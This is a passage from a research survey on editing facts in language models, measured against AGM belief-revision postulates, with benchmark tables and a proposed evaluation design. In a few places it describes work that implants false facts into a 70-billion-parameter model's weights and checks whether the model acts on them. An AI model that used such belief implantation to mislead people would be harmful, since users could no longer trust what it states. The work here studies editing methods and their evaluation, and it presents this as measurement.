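|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, MEMIT | 98.9 | 88.6 | 73.7 |
| GPT-J, MEMIT with CoME | 99.4 | 91.1 | 73.2 |
| GPT-J, PMET | 99.5 | 92.8 | 71.4 |
| GPT-J, PMET with CoME | 99.8 | 95.3 | 70.3 |
| Llama-3, PMET | 90.5 | 79.2 | 75.3 |
| Llama-3, PMET with CoME | 92.4 | 83.6 | 73.3 |

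The gains are small, and locality falls slightly in each case. Forgetting first also improved fine-tuning only slightly, with F-Learning reaching an efficacy of 30.5 percent on GPT-J, compared with 29.0 percent for ordinary fine-tuning.

It is unclear whether CoME reduces contradictions. Efficacy on CounterFact rises whenever the new answer becomes more probable than the old one, so the small gains could reflect a weaker old belief. But none of the paper's metrics measures whether the model still affirms the old fact or denies the new one. The only direct evidence is a case study of an edit that changes the language of the Spanish newspaper *El Correo* to English. With PMET alone, GPT-J wrote that the newspaper's editor accepts letters only in English but can't read English, and Llama-3 gave the language as "English Spanish". With CoME added, both models mentioned English and not Spanish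 as the newspaper's language.

Stronger unlearning might remove more of the old belief, but when Jung and colleagues raised α in their tests with MEMIT on GPT-J, locality fell while efficacy and paraphrase scores rose.

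## Is portability a test of logical closure?

A portability question tests whether the model draws a conclusion from the edited fact. A wrong answer violates closure only if the model still holds the other facts that the inference needs. When an edit conflicts with earlier beliefs, the AGM postulates don't determine which of those facts survive, so a benchmark with one correct answer per question requires more than closure.

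### Three ways to move the Eiffel Tower

Most portability questions have the same form. The edit adds p, the model already holds a background fact q, and p and q together imply r. The tester asks for r:

- p: The Eiffel Tower is in Rome.
- q: Rome is in Italy, and whatever is in a city is in that city's country.
- r: The Eiffel Tower is in Italy.

If p and q together entail r, closure requires r to be in K∗p whenever both p and q are. The success postulate guarantees that p is in K∗p, but when the edit conflicts with existing beliefs, no postulate guarantees that q is.

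Before the edit, the model believed that the Eiffel Tower was in France and that Rome was in Italy. Suppose it also believes that every city is in some country and that no building is in two countries. It can then respond to p, "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome", in at least three ways. It can keep the belief that Rome is in Italy, conclude that the tower is in Italy, and give up the belief that the tower is in France. It can keep the belief that the tower is in France, conclude that Rome is in France, and give up the belief that Rome is in Italy. Or it can give up both beliefs and leave open which country the tower and Rome are in.

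| Statement | Keeps Rome in Italy | Keeps the tower in France | Keeps neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tower is in Rome | held | held | held |
| Rome is in Italy | held | rejected | open |
| The tower is in France | rejected | held | open |
| The tower is in Italy | held | rejected | open |
| Benchmark's verdict | correct | wrong | wrong |

Each result is consistent and closed, and contains p. Inclusion and vacuity hold because the edit conflicts with K, and extensionality holds as long as the agent makes the same choice for every equivalent wording of p. All three revisions therefore satisfy the six postulates.

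There are good reasons to prefer the first. If Rome is in France, so is the Colosseum. Cohen and colleagues use this same change as an example of an edit with many consequences, since it also affects the language spoken in Rome. They call the number of facts affected the edit's severity. An agent who wants to disturb few beliefs should give up the tower's country before Rome's. Hase and colleagues cite a similar principle from the belief revision literature, that an agent should give up the beliefs with the least explanatory power and informational value. In AGM, the selection function encodes such preferences. A portability benchmark in effect fixes that function in advance by keeping facts about the new object and dropping conclusions that depended on the old one.

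A non-conflicting edit, such as the one about Marta Veld's birthplace, needs no such judgement because the result has to be K+p. The edited model must retain "Rome is in Italy" and infer that she was born in Italy.

The two cases differ in what a wrong answer shows. The table assumes that the model held q before the edit.

| After the edit, the model | Violated by a conflicting edit | Violated by a non-conflicting edit |
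|---|---|---|
| doesn't hold p | success | success |
| holds p but not q | none of the six | vacuity |
| holds p and q but not r | closure | closure |

A portability score combines all three rows. If an edited model still places the tower in France, the tester can learn more by asking which country Rome is in. The answer "France" would suggest an odd but coherent revision, while "Italy" would mean that the model holds both premises but doesn't draw the conclusion.

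### Do benchmarks check the background fact?

Most benchmarks check the background fact q only before the edit. For the one-hop questions in *Editing Large Language Models*, a model generated a fact q about each edit's new object, and GPT-4 turned it into a question about the subject. The researchers then asked the unedited model to complete q, dropped the cases where it failed, and had people check the rest. The survey *Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* likewise requires q to be in the "pre-trained knowledge". Neither procedure detects whether the edit removed q.

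*MQuAKE* (Zhong, Wu and colleagues, 2023) does check after the edit. Its questions chain two to four facts, and it reports how often the edited model recalls every fact in the chain when asked about each separately. *CaKE* (2025) scores each step of the chain as well as the final answer. *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (2026) separately scores the edited fact, the unedited fact and the two-step question. *Addressing the Reasoning Gap* (2026) reports only recall of the edited fact, accuracy on the whole chain and results on unrelated knowledge.

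Separate averages give a lower limit on closure failures. If a model holds premise p in a share a of the cases, premise q in a share b and conclusion r in a share c, it holds both premises in at least a + b − 1 of them. Closure therefore fails in at least a + b − 1 − c of the cases. With scores of 95, 90 and 50 percent, it fails in at least 35 percent. The true rate could be higher, because the model may hold r in some cases where it lacks a premise.

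Some portability questions go beyond closure in another way, because p and q don't imply r. In one example from *Editing Large Language Models*, an edit changes Watts Humphrey's university from Trinity College to the University of Michigan. The model should then say that he lived in Ann Arbor as a student rather than Dublin. That is a reasonable guess, but students can live in a neighbouring town. Cohen and colleagues mention that a new football team might change both Lionel Messi's league and his country of residence. His league can be deduced from his team if the model knows which league the team plays in, but his country of residence is only likely. After a non-conflicting edit, an AGM agent that lacks a rule linking the edited fact to the answer must leave such questions open to satisfy inclusion.

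Portability also has no settled definition. *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* (2026) restricts it to questions that use the edited fact as an intermediate step, such as which country created the genre of music that Hamid Drake plays. *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (2026) includes aliases, causal relationships and reversed relations. Only the narrower definition consistently matches the pattern of p, q and r.

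### What the tests found

The first portability results, for GPT-J, showed a large gap between accepting a fact and using it. The table gives percentages from *Editing Large Language Models*. SERAC stores edits in a memory and passes related questions to a second model, and T-Patcher adds a neuron for each mistake it corrects.

| Editor | Efficacy on zsRE | One-hop questions |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning one layer | 54.7 | 1.3 |
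| T-Patcher | 97.1 | 3.1 |
| SERAC | 90.2 | 5.5 |
| MEND | 98.2 | 11.3 |
| ROME | 99.2 | 50.9 |
| MEMIT | 99.2 | 52.7 |
| IKE | 100.0 | 55.4 |

A larger model hardly helped. On GPT-NeoX, which has 20 billion parameters, ROME scored 51.0 percent and IKE 59.0.

RippleEdits, the benchmark by Cohen and colleagues, divides the consequences of an edit more finely. Suppose that an edit gives the singer Prince a new sibling. Four of the benchmark's criteria then test what should follow:

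- Logical generalization uses rules about the relation itself. Since being a sibling is symmetric, Prince is also the new person's sibling.
- Compositionality I combines the edit with a fact about the new object, such as the new sibling's profession.
- Compositionality II starts from another subject, for example by asking for the siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records, who is Prince.
- Subject aliasing asks about Prince Roger Nelson.

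The first three fit the pattern of p, q and r if q includes the rule or the linked fact. Aliasing also fits, with "Prince is Prince Roger Nelson" as q.

The table shows early results and later ones from *SUIT* (2025), which introduces an editor of the same name. Scores are percentages. The GPT-2 rows are averages over the benchmark's three subsets, and the other rows are for edits to popular subjects.

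| Source | Editor | Logical generalization | Compositionality I | Compositionality II | Aliasing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues | ROME on GPT-2 | 26.5 | 37.9 | 37.7 | – |
| Cohen and colleagues | MEMIT on GPT-2 | 29.0 | 35.3 | 39.1 | – |
| Cohen and colleagues | In-context on GPT-3 | 31.0 | 86.1 | 65.6 | 100 |
| *SUIT* | MEMIT | 18.8 | 25.6 | 0.0 | 13.1 |
| *SUIT* | AlphaEdit | 21.0 | 48.2 | 0.0 | 100 |
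| *SUIT* | SUIT | 25.7 | 49.7 | 0.0 | 100 |

Newer editors have made little progress on logical generalization, which *ChainEdit* (2025) calls the most challenging category. GPT-3 did poorly on these questions partly because it often declined to answer. It abstained on 49 percent of a sample of 100, compared with 28 percent for the much smaller LLaMA. After a conflicting edit, an abstention could correspond to the third revision in the tower example, in which the agent gives up more than the benchmark expects and leaves r open.

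Compositionality II questions need the edited fact in their second step, after the model has worked out who founded the record label. The zeros on these questions may occur because the editors change the wrong layers for this purpose. According to *CaKE*, AlphaEdit and MEMIT modify early layers, while a method called IFMET also edits later ones to improve multi-hop reasoning.

The rows are only roughly comparable, however. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) runs the same 100 popular edits on diffusion models and warns that the benchmark only scores edits that pass a success check. Between 18 and 99 edits passed, depending on the model and editor, so the averages cover different subsets of the edits.

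MQuAKE gives the clearest evidence about closure. One of its edits changes the creator of the film *WALL-E* from Andrew Stanton to James Watt, and another moves the headquarters of the University of Glasgow, Watt's employer, to Beijing. The test question is which city the employer of *WALL-E*'s creator is headquartered in. The correct answer changes from Emeryville, where Pixar is, to Beijing. Each chain of facts has three wordings of its question, and a model passes if it answers any of them correctly.

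The table shows the percentages for GPT-J. In the last column, the researchers prompted the model to write out its reasoning.

| Editor | Recalls every single fact | Answers the chained question | Answers it with written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 40.5 | 39.5 |
| MEND | 60.4 | 8.0 | 11.7 |
| ROME | 84.6 | 7.4 | 19.9 |
| MEMIT | 91.3 | 7.0 | 11.8 |

After MEMIT editing, the model held all the premises in 91.3 percent of the cases but reached the conclusion in only 7.0 percent. So in at least 84.3 percent of the cases, it held all the premises and still gave a wrong answer. The choice of which beliefs to give up can't explain these failures, because the model had kept the ones the inference needed.

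Results were similar on a second dataset, built from real changes to facts in Wikidata between April 2021 and April 2023. After editing with MEMIT, GPT-J recalled all the single facts 98.9 percent of the time but answered only 0.3 percent of the chained questions.

These models and editors are now old, but the weakness persists in newer ones. When Slocum and colleagues used AlphaEdit to implant false facts in Llama 3.3 70B, it often instilled one aspect or consequence of a fact without producing a coherent set of beliefs. *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* (October 2026) still lists reasoning with edited facts among the significant limitations of current methods.

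### When the right answer is unclear

A single correct answer also presupposes that somebody knows what the edit implies. Hase and colleagues describe two reasons why this can be hard.

One problem is that the right conclusion can depend on the model's background beliefs, as in the raven paradox. If a model wrongly believes that the University of Michigan is in Detroit, it should conclude that Watts Humphrey studied in Detroit. The benchmark would mark this valid inference as wrong, unless a check on the unedited model had removed the question. Such checks work for a single linked fact, but a model may hold other relevant beliefs that nobody thought to ask about. Hase and colleagues therefore want testers to look for relevant background beliefs before they blame the edit for a surprising conclusion.

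Another problem is that an edit can be consistent with many possible worlds. Suppose an edit makes Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau compatriots. They could both be American, both Canadian or both from a third country. The philosopher David Lewis proposed choosing the possible world most similar to the actual one, but in cases like this it is unclear which world that is. Many simple edits raise the same problem, especially negative ones. For example, an edit saying that the British prime minister no longer lives at 10 Downing Street doesn't specify where the prime minister lives instead.

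AGM handles such cases more easily than a benchmark does. An agent can give up her beliefs about both men's nationalities and accept only that they are the same. The only correct answer to "What is Obama's nationality?" is then that she doesn't know. Closure still requires her to accept that if Obama is Canadian, so is Trudeau. Similarly, in all three revisions of the tower example, the Eiffel Tower is in the same country as Rome, although which country that is differs between them.

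Very large changes are even harder to evaluate. Hase and colleagues ask whether, if the moon were made of cheese, the Apollo missions would have brought back cheese and reported it as rock. Nobody can determine the correct answer without knowing which of its other beliefs the model should keep.

### Describing an event instead of a fact

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *EVEDIT*, propose to make the edit itself more informative. Their example moves the Eiffel Tower to Tokyo, after which a model can't keep both "Tokyo is in Japan" and "The Eiffel Tower is in France". They call the set of old beliefs that an edit holds fixed its deduction anchor. With A for the anchor, their rule for editing a belief set K is:

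D = {k ∈ K : ¬k ∈ Cn(A ∪ {p})}

K′ = Cn((K \ D) ∪ {p})

The model deletes every old belief that the new fact and the anchor together contradict, then adds the new fact and draws the consequences. If the anchor contains "Tokyo is in Japan", the model deletes its old belief about which country the tower is in.

Liu and colleagues argue that earlier work made one of two mistakes, using either an empty anchor or the largest possible one. With an empty anchor, the model deletes only what the new fact contradicts by itself, so it keeps both beliefs about countries and ends up with a contradiction. The largest possible anchor contains everything that the new fact doesn't contradict by itself, including both beliefs about countries, so it conflicts with the edit from the start.

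An anchor partly serves the purpose of AGM's selection function, which is to choose which old beliefs to keep. But AGM can revise by a bare fact p without contradiction, whatever the selection function, because it removes enough beliefs that ¬p no longer follows. The contradictions therefore come from a deletion rule that considers old beliefs one at a time, rather than from the lack of an anchor. An anchor is still useful because a bare fact doesn't determine which consistent revision to choose.

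The rule also causes a problem when the belief set is closed, as the paper assumes K to be. If K contains "The tower is in France", it also contains "The tower is in France or Marta Veld is a painter" and "The tower is in France or Marta Veld is not a painter". If neither the new fact nor the anchor settles her profession, neither statement is contradicted, so both remain. Together they imply that the tower is in France. The paper doesn't discuss this consequence of its definitions. Applying the rule to a plain list of facts avoids the problem and is closer to what the experiments do.

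Liu and colleagues replace each fact with a description of an event and let the description imply what stays the same, rather than listing anchors. For the tower, the description might be that engineers took it apart and rebuilt it in Rome, which leaves little reason to think that Rome has changed countries. To build the benchmark, they had GPT-3.5 remove CounterFact edits that could not happen as future events, write descriptions for the others, and produce five questions for each. At least one question had to be impossible to answer from the description, so that the correct response was "I don't know".

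The paper also introduced an editor, Self-Edit, in which the model writes questions about the event, answers them with the description in its prompt, and then trains on those questions and answers. The table shows how well Llama-2-7B-chat's answers agreed with the edit, scored automatically from 0 to 1, when the model was edited with one event at a time.

| Editor | Answerable questions | Unanswerable questions |
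|---|---|---|
| None | 0.347 | 0.372 |
| ROME | 0.344 | 0.270 |
| MEMIT | 0.342 | 0.281 |
| GRACE, better setting | 0.441 | 0.317 |
| Self-Edit | 0.523 | 0.403 |
| Description in the prompt | 0.739 | 0.405 |

ROME and MEMIT, which received the event as a series of separate facts, did no better than no edit at all. Putting the description in the prompt worked best for single events, but its score on answerable questions fell to 0.495 with 59 descriptions at once, while Self-Edit stayed at 0.523. Self-Edit answered "I don't know" to only 32 percent of the unanswerable questions, and about 70 percent of its "I don't know" answers were to questions it should have answered.

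Event descriptions also change the task from AGM revision to update, because they report a change in the world. The old belief was true before the change, so the model should still output that the tower used to be in Paris. Corrections of mistakes, such as a wrong birthplace, don't fit this format, because a person's birthplace can't change.

Slocum and colleagues use a similar device, though theirs doesn't have to describe a change. For each false fact, they write a "universe context", several paragraphs giving the background and implications of a world in which the fact is true. If gravity follows an inverse cube law, for example, the text can specify whether a year on Earth has a different length or some mechanism keeps it the same. A tester can then compare the model's answers with the description instead of guessing which of many possible worlds the edit was meant to produce.

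### Failed edit or limited reasoning?

Even when the correct answer is clear, closure sets a standard that no person or language model meets. Almeida and Casals describe it as expressing logical omniscience, the assumption that agents are aware of everything that follows from their beliefs. A wrong answer might therefore reflect the limits of a model's reasoning more than a flaw in the edit.

One reply to this objection uses Isaac Levi's reading of K as a set of commitments. On this reading, a model that holds p and q is committed to r even if it fails to meet that commitment by answering "I don't know".

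If the belief set is the set of the model's commitments, it is closed by definition, so no portability score could count against closure. The score would measure how far the model's answers match its commitments. A portability failure with both premises intact is a real violation of closure only if the belief set is a record of the model's actual answers, and even then it may be excusable.

How much inference to reasonably expect is a separate question. Hase and colleagues note that an agent with other goals shouldn't spend all its time making its beliefs coherent. A person who sees something puzzling, for example, thinks about it for a while and then moves on. They also note that comparisons of editing methods don't hold computation fixed, so an editor could get better results by working through more consequences.

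Unedited models also often fail to combine two facts. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) reviews evidence for this "compositionality gap", including findings that a model may identify the intermediate person or place but not use it in its later layers. The gap appears even when all the facts are in the prompt. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) gave models three people's birth years and three statements that one person was born in the same year as another, then asked for a year that required combining two of these facts. The models had to answer without writing out any steps. When the prompt stated the year directly, every model was right at least 99.1 percent of the time. On the two-step question, only the largest standard models, with 8 billion parameters and a trillion tokens of training text, reached about 50 percent, compared with 33.3 percent for guessing. Adding 500 tokens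 of unrelated text removed most of their advantage over guessing.

A model's ability to combine two facts seems to depend on both its architecture and its training. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, used an artificial corpus to test two-step questions whose intermediate entity appeared in no two-step training example. A standard transformer answered almost none of them. Zhang and Chen also designed models that process the input twice and pass the intermediate entity from the first round to the second. Two of the three versions answered almost perfectly when trained only to predict the answers. When such a model was trained to predict every token, as ordinary language models are, its accuracy on the two-step questions rose and then fell, although it could still recall both facts.

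A fair test of an edit therefore needs a control that uses the same kind of inference about unedited facts. In MQuAKE's control, GPT-J recalled every fact in the chains before any edit but still missed 59.5 percent of the chained questions. After editing with MEMIT, it missed at least 92 percent of the questions for which it recalled every fact. Much of the failure existed before editing, and the edits made it considerably worse.

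This control isn't perfect, because a model can answer a question about real facts without any inference. Its training text may well have included the name of the British prime minister's spouse, but it can't have included the answer to a question about James Watt and *WALL-E*. *Can Knowledge Editing Really Correct Hallucinations?* (2024) found signs of such shortcuts. The unedited models scored zero on the facts to be corrected, yet they correctly answered some questions that depended on those facts through two to six steps. After editing, most methods scored below this starting level, and only in-context editing improved on it slightly. A correct answer is thus weak evidence of closure if the model could give it without holding the premises.

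A second control avoids memorised answers by supplying the new facts from outside the model. Zhong and colleagues built MeLLo, which leaves the model unchanged and keeps the edits in a separate memory. It splits a chained question into simple ones, has the model answer each, and checks every answer against the memory. When the memory held the edits for one question at a time, GPT-J answered 38.9 percent of the chained questions. The unedited model scored 39.5 percent on the old facts with written reasoning, and ROME, the best of the weight editors on this measure, scored 19.9 percent. So GPT-J could combine the new facts about as well as its old ones when it worked in steps and could look them up. MeLLo's score fell to 14.2 percent when the memory held the edits for 3,000 questions and it had to find the right facts in a much larger collection.

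The comparison by Slocum and colleagues is closer to current practice, since it uses a 70-billion-parameter model and tests consequences that are several steps away. One false fact was that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. The researchers asked for smart oven code, safety rules for a commercial bakery, and a rough estimate of a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how long ovens last. Models given a false fact in their prompt or training documents generally used it in such tasks, unless the fact was absurd. The model edited with AlphaEdit generally did not. These tasks call for plausible inference more than strict deduction, so they don't measure closure exactly. But a general inability to reason can't explain why only the AlphaEdit model generally failed, because all three methods used the same model, and the AlphaEdit edits were single sentences drawn from the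 same description as the training documents.

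## What have direct tests of the postulates found in language models?

Language models mostly accept new information and stay consistent with it, but they often change too many or too few of their other beliefs. The tests that found this put both the old beliefs and the new information in the prompt and leave the weights alone. They measure how a model responds to information it reads, whereas editing benchmarks measure the effects of a change made to the model from outside. Wilie, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2024), in *Belief Revision*, write that changing a model's parameters is "not a rational process of the model itself".

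The advantage of testing with a prompt is that the tester knows the old beliefs. If the prompt lists the premises and the model is to use nothing else, K is whatever follows from them, so the tester can work out in advance whether the new statement p conflicts with K and what K+p contains. For beliefs a model acquired in training, the tester has to estimate both from probes. The closest equivalent in editing is the work of Hase and colleagues, who trained a model on facts they had generated about an artificial world.

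### AGM-Bench

*AGM-Bench*, from 2026, is the first benchmark built on AGM theory. It has 2,400 synthetic reasoning scenarios of controlled logical complexity and tests six postulates: success, consistency, inclusion, vacuity, extensionality and preservation. All seven frontier models in the study satisfied success and consistency at high rates but systematically violated inclusion and preservation.

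Compared with the textbook list in *System of Spheres-based Two Level Credibility-limited Revisions* (2023), AGM-Bench leaves out closure and adds preservation. *Revisable Justified Belief* (2015) uses "preservation" as another name for vacuity, while Shear and Fitelson use it for the weaker condition that old beliefs survive. Both conditions apply only when the new information doesn't conflict with K. AGM-Bench describes preservation as "stability of unrelated beliefs", which has no such limit and is closer to Parikh's relevance axiom.

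The benchmark's description of inclusion as "minimal change" is also broader than the postulate, which restricts only what an agent may add. An agent who drops half her beliefs after learning something consistent with them violates vacuity but not inclusion.

The meaning of the inclusion result depends on which scenarios it comes from. The benchmark presents models with "potentially contradictory information", but inclusion can't fail when the new information conflicts with K. If the score counts failures in scenarios with a conflict, it measures a stricter principle than AGM's. If the failures come only from scenarios without a conflict, and the scoring uses the textbook definition, the models drew conclusions that didn't follow from anything in the prompt.

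AGM-Bench also covers series of revisions, using postulates that the computer scientists Adnan Darwiche and Judea Pearl added to AGM. One of them requires that when a later input contradicts an earlier one, the agent ends up as if she had heard only the later one. For example, if she believes that the Eiffel Tower is not in Rome, hears that it is, and then hears that it isn't, she should return to exactly her original beliefs.

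The models did badly on such series of revisions. They held on to retracted information and gave up beliefs that the new evidence didn't affect. Models trained to reason, such as o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, handled single revisions better than ordinary chat models but got worse faster over a series.

### Does the new premise undermine the conclusion?

Results on Belief-R, an earlier benchmark, depend heavily on which answers count as correct. Wilie and colleagues based it on a task that psychologists use to study human reasoning. The model first reads two premises, for example that if a student has an essay to finish, she will study late in the library, and that she has an essay to finish. It should conclude that she will study late in the library. It then reads a third premise.

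In 670 "maintain" questions, the third premise is another reason for the same conclusion, such as having textbooks to read, and the conclusion should stand. In 1,074 "update" questions, the third premise is something else she would need, such as the library staying open, so the expected answer is that she may or may not study late. Human annotators classified each question, and the dataset includes only those on which at least four out of five agreed.

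The researchers tested about 30 models. The table gives the accuracy, in percent, of some of the larger ones when they were not prompted to reason step by step.

| Model | Update | Maintain | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 16.8 | 86.7 | 51.7 |
| Llama-3 70B | 11.0 | 92.1 | 51.5 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 19.7 | 82.7 | 51.2 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 35.4 | 36.6 | 36.0 |

A model that drew the first conclusion correctly and never changed it would average 50 percent, and the best models scored barely higher. Asking them to reason step by step made little difference on average.

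Wilie and colleagues conclude that the models can't revise their beliefs. By AGM's standards, however, the expected answer to the update questions is wrong if the premises mean what they literally say. Write e for "she has an essay to finish", s for "she will study late" and o for "the library stays open":

1. The first two premises are e → s and e, so K contains s.
2. The third premise, o → s, doesn't conflict with K. Vacuity requires the result to be K+p, which still contains s.
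3. Suppose the third premise really means that she will study late only if the library is open, or s → o. This doesn't conflict with K either. The agent should keep s and conclude that the library will stay open.

The expected answer makes sense if the first premise is a rule of thumb that holds only in normal circumstances. People often use "if" this way, but under AGM's consequence operation, adding a premise never removes a conclusion. The question is also explicitly about what "necessarily had to follow" from the premises. A low update score may therefore come from a model that follows classical logic, or from one that ignores the third premise. The maintain questions test vacuity more fairly, and most of the larger models did reasonably well on them.

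### Withdrawing a premise

Later benchmarks also take information away. In 2025, Helwe, AlRashed and Orabona, in *ReviseQA*, moved the test to conversations of several turns, with premises both added and retracted. Dhanda (2026), in *DeltaLogic*, makes one small change to the premises of an existing logic problem and asks the same question again. There are four kinds of change:

- adding a premise that supports the statement in question
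- adding a fact that defeats it
- removing a premise that supported it
- adding an irrelevant fact

Dhanda ran the models on subsets of 30 and 20 problems from the full set of 100. In the table, inertia is the share of cases in which a model kept its old answer when it should have changed it, and over-flip is the share in which it changed an answer it should have kept. Both include only cases where the first answer was right. Abstention is the share of second answers that were "Uncertain". All figures are percentages.

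| Model | Problems | First answer correct | Second answer correct | Inertia | Over-flip | Abstention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 30 | 30.0 | 40.0 | 40.0 | 0 | 100 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 30 | 66.7 | 46.7 | 60.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 20 | 65.0 | 45.0 | 60.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Phi-4-mini | 20 | 95.0 | 85.0 | 20.0 | 10.0 | 35.0 |

With 20 problems, one answer changes accuracy by five points, so the differences between models mean little. The pattern within one model is more informative. Qwen3-1.7B got every case right when the new premise supported the statement, and every case wrong when a premise was removed or a defeating fact was added. Abstention should be reported separately, because the smallest model answered "Uncertain" every time, which is the right answer after a supporting premise is removed.

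Removing a premise is a contraction rather than a revision, and AGM is more permissive about contraction than DeltaLogic is. Suppose K contains "The tower is in Rome", the rule that if it is in Rome, it is in Italy, and the conclusion that it is in Italy. An agent who contracts K by the first statement may still believe that the tower is in Italy, because that belief alone doesn't imply that it is in Rome. A closed belief set doesn't record which beliefs rest on which others. DeltaLogic instead treats the premises as a belief base and derives the consequences of those that remain, so some of what it counts as inertia would be acceptable in AGM.

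Park, Lim and Choi (2026), in *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?*, use the same method. The correct answer is whatever follows from E₀ \ R, where E₀ is the original evidence and R is the withdrawn part. They also include cases where the conclusion survives because other evidence supports it. In the simplest task, the model must choose the candidate with priority or, if nobody has priority, the one with the highest score. Candidate B has both priority and the highest score, so B is still the right choice after the user withdraws B's priority.

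The table gives average accuracy for ten open-weight models, in percent. FOLIO and ProofWriter are collections of logic problems, and bAbI tests whether a model can track a changing situation.

| Task | Before withdrawal | Answer should stay | Answer should change | Should stay, with reasoning | Should change, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate choice | 100 | 46.7 | 93.1 | 74.5 | 91.8 |
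| bAbI | 76.1 | 64.5 | 56.4 | 79.8 | 80.1 |
| FOLIO | 63.1 | 30.9 | 81.3 | 53.5 | 80.9 |
| ProofWriter | 52.7 | 28.6 | 42.3 | 41.2 | 58.4 |

In the candidate task, the models often dropped B along with its priority. Under both AGM and the belief-base approach, closure requires a model to choose B as long as it keeps the rule and the scores.

Whether a model holds on to old answers or gives them up depends on the task. Dhanda's Qwen models held on to them and the models Park and colleagues tested gave them up, but Qwen3-4B, which is in both studies, did both. In Dhanda's sample, it never changed its answer correctly after losing a supporting premise in a ProofWriter problem, and Park and colleagues found that it did so only 15.4 percent of the time. In their candidate task, it made every necessary change but kept the right answer only 29.2 percent of the time. A result from one kind of scenario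 therefore may not hold for another.

Telling models to review the remaining evidence raised their accuracy on the "should stay" cases by only 3.2 points on average. Fine-tuning them on a task raised it by 31.5 to 53.2 points on that task. But training on the candidate task added only 2 to 6 points on the other three tasks, so the models may have learned the task more than the general skill.

Without the "should stay" cases, the models would have looked nearly perfect at choosing candidates. Singh (2026), in *On Scope Classification and Current Knowledge-Editing Benchmarks*, found a similar gap in editing data. Memory-based editors must decide for each question whether a stored fact applies. Singh tried every available action on 1,689 questions from three datasets, including CounterFact and MQuAKE, and found no question for which only ignoring the memory worked. The expected answer was always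 the new one, so an editor could use its memory every time without lowering its score.

### The same fact in the prompt and in the weights

A few studies have given models the same new facts both by prompting and by editing. Slocum and colleagues found that a prompted model used an implanted fact in practical tasks, while a model edited with AlphaEdit generally didn't. Singh's comparison is broader and uses 100 edits from RippleEdits, with the same subjects for every method. The table shows the percentage of correct answers. INLAY is Singh's own editor, which doesn't change the weights but pushes the model's output towards a stored answer when a question seems to match.

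| Method | GPT-J | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Fact in the prompt | 39.6 | 43.8 |
| WISE | 34.3 | 14.2 |
| INLAY | 22.5 | 28.7 |
| AlphaEdit | 14.1 | 16.8 |
| ROME | 13.1 | 14.5 |
| No edit | 7.4 | 15.2 |

On Qwen2.5-7B, ROME did slightly worse than no edit, although Singh had checked that the edits were in place. The same model got nearly three times as many answers right when the fact was in its context. WISE is harder to compare because its edits accumulated, while the other methods applied each edit to a fresh copy of the model.

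Some of the prompt's advantage may come from copying the answer out of the prompt. *PropMEND* (2025) found that in 31.9 percent of the RippleEdits questions about an edit's consequences, the answer appears word for word in the edited fact. If the new fact is that Nicholas is Prince's sibling, a model can answer who Nicholas's sibling is by repeating "Prince" from the prompt. A fairer comparison would leave such questions out.

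Storing a fact in weights doesn't have to cause this gap, though. In *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories*, Gao, Kujanpää and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-32B realistic updates, such as a fictional new chief executive for McDonald's. The editing methods ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit had an efficacy of 90 to 97 percent, but a portability of only 3 to 4 percent. When the model reasoned step by step before answering, the methods' efficacy fell to between 5 and 18 percent.

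Their own method starts from the model's behaviour with the new information in its prompt. The model reads a background story c about the change and answers questions q that need the new fact as an intermediate step. A copy of the model then learns to give the same responses r, mostly without seeing the story. Training minimises the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two:

D( p(r | c, q) ‖ p′(r | q) )

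where p is the original model and p′ the edited copy. Portability reached 93.8 percent, and 94.4 percent with step-by-step reasoning. In effect, the method treats revision in the prompt as the correct K∗p and tries to reproduce it in the weights. The copy can therefore inherit the prompted model's mistakes, including any tendency to drop conclusions that are still justified.

Counterfactual edits were less stable. On MQuAKE, the same method's portability fell from 89.0 to 43.6 percent when the model reasoned before answering. In one case, its reasoning first gave Japan's official language as Swedish, then corrected this to Japanese. Training on the prompted model's reasoning as well as its answers raised the score to 83.0 percent.

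Gao and colleagues also found that models don't always accept a fact stated in the prompt. When the prompt gave the bare fact without a story, the model sometimes wrote in its reasoning that the user wanted it to use the fact and that it had to do so even if the fact was false. Copies trained on such reasoning treated the fact as a temporary assumption. A high success rate with prompting, like the one in AGM-Bench, may therefore partly reflect models supposing that p is true without accepting it.

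## Which tests based on the postulates could be added to an editing benchmark?

An editing benchmark could test all six basic postulates by asking a model the same yes-or-no questions before and after each edit. Two more tests would check whether the result changes when a model receives several edits together instead of one by one, or in a different order. *AGM-Bench* tests the postulates on beliefs stated in a prompt, but no published benchmark seems to run the full set on edited models. The designs below follow from the definitions, and several borrow parts from existing work.

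### Questioning the unedited model first

Inclusion and vacuity can fail only if an edit doesn't conflict with what the model already holds, so the tester has to find that out before editing anything:

1. For each edit, write down the new statement p, its negation ¬p and a list of probes. The probes should cover the edited subject, its neighbours, distant subjects and general rules such as "No building is in two cities".
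2. Ask the unedited model whether each statement is true. Let R be the set of statements it says yes to.
3. Classify the edit using the table below.
4. Apply the edit to a fresh copy of the original model and ask the same questions again. Let R_p be the set of statements the edited model says yes to.

| Yes to p? | Yes to ¬p? | Class of edit | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | yes | conflicting | all tests except those for inclusion and vacuity |
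| no | no | non-conflicting | all tests |
| yes | no | already held | inclusion and vacuity only, since nothing should change |
| yes | yes | contradictory | none |

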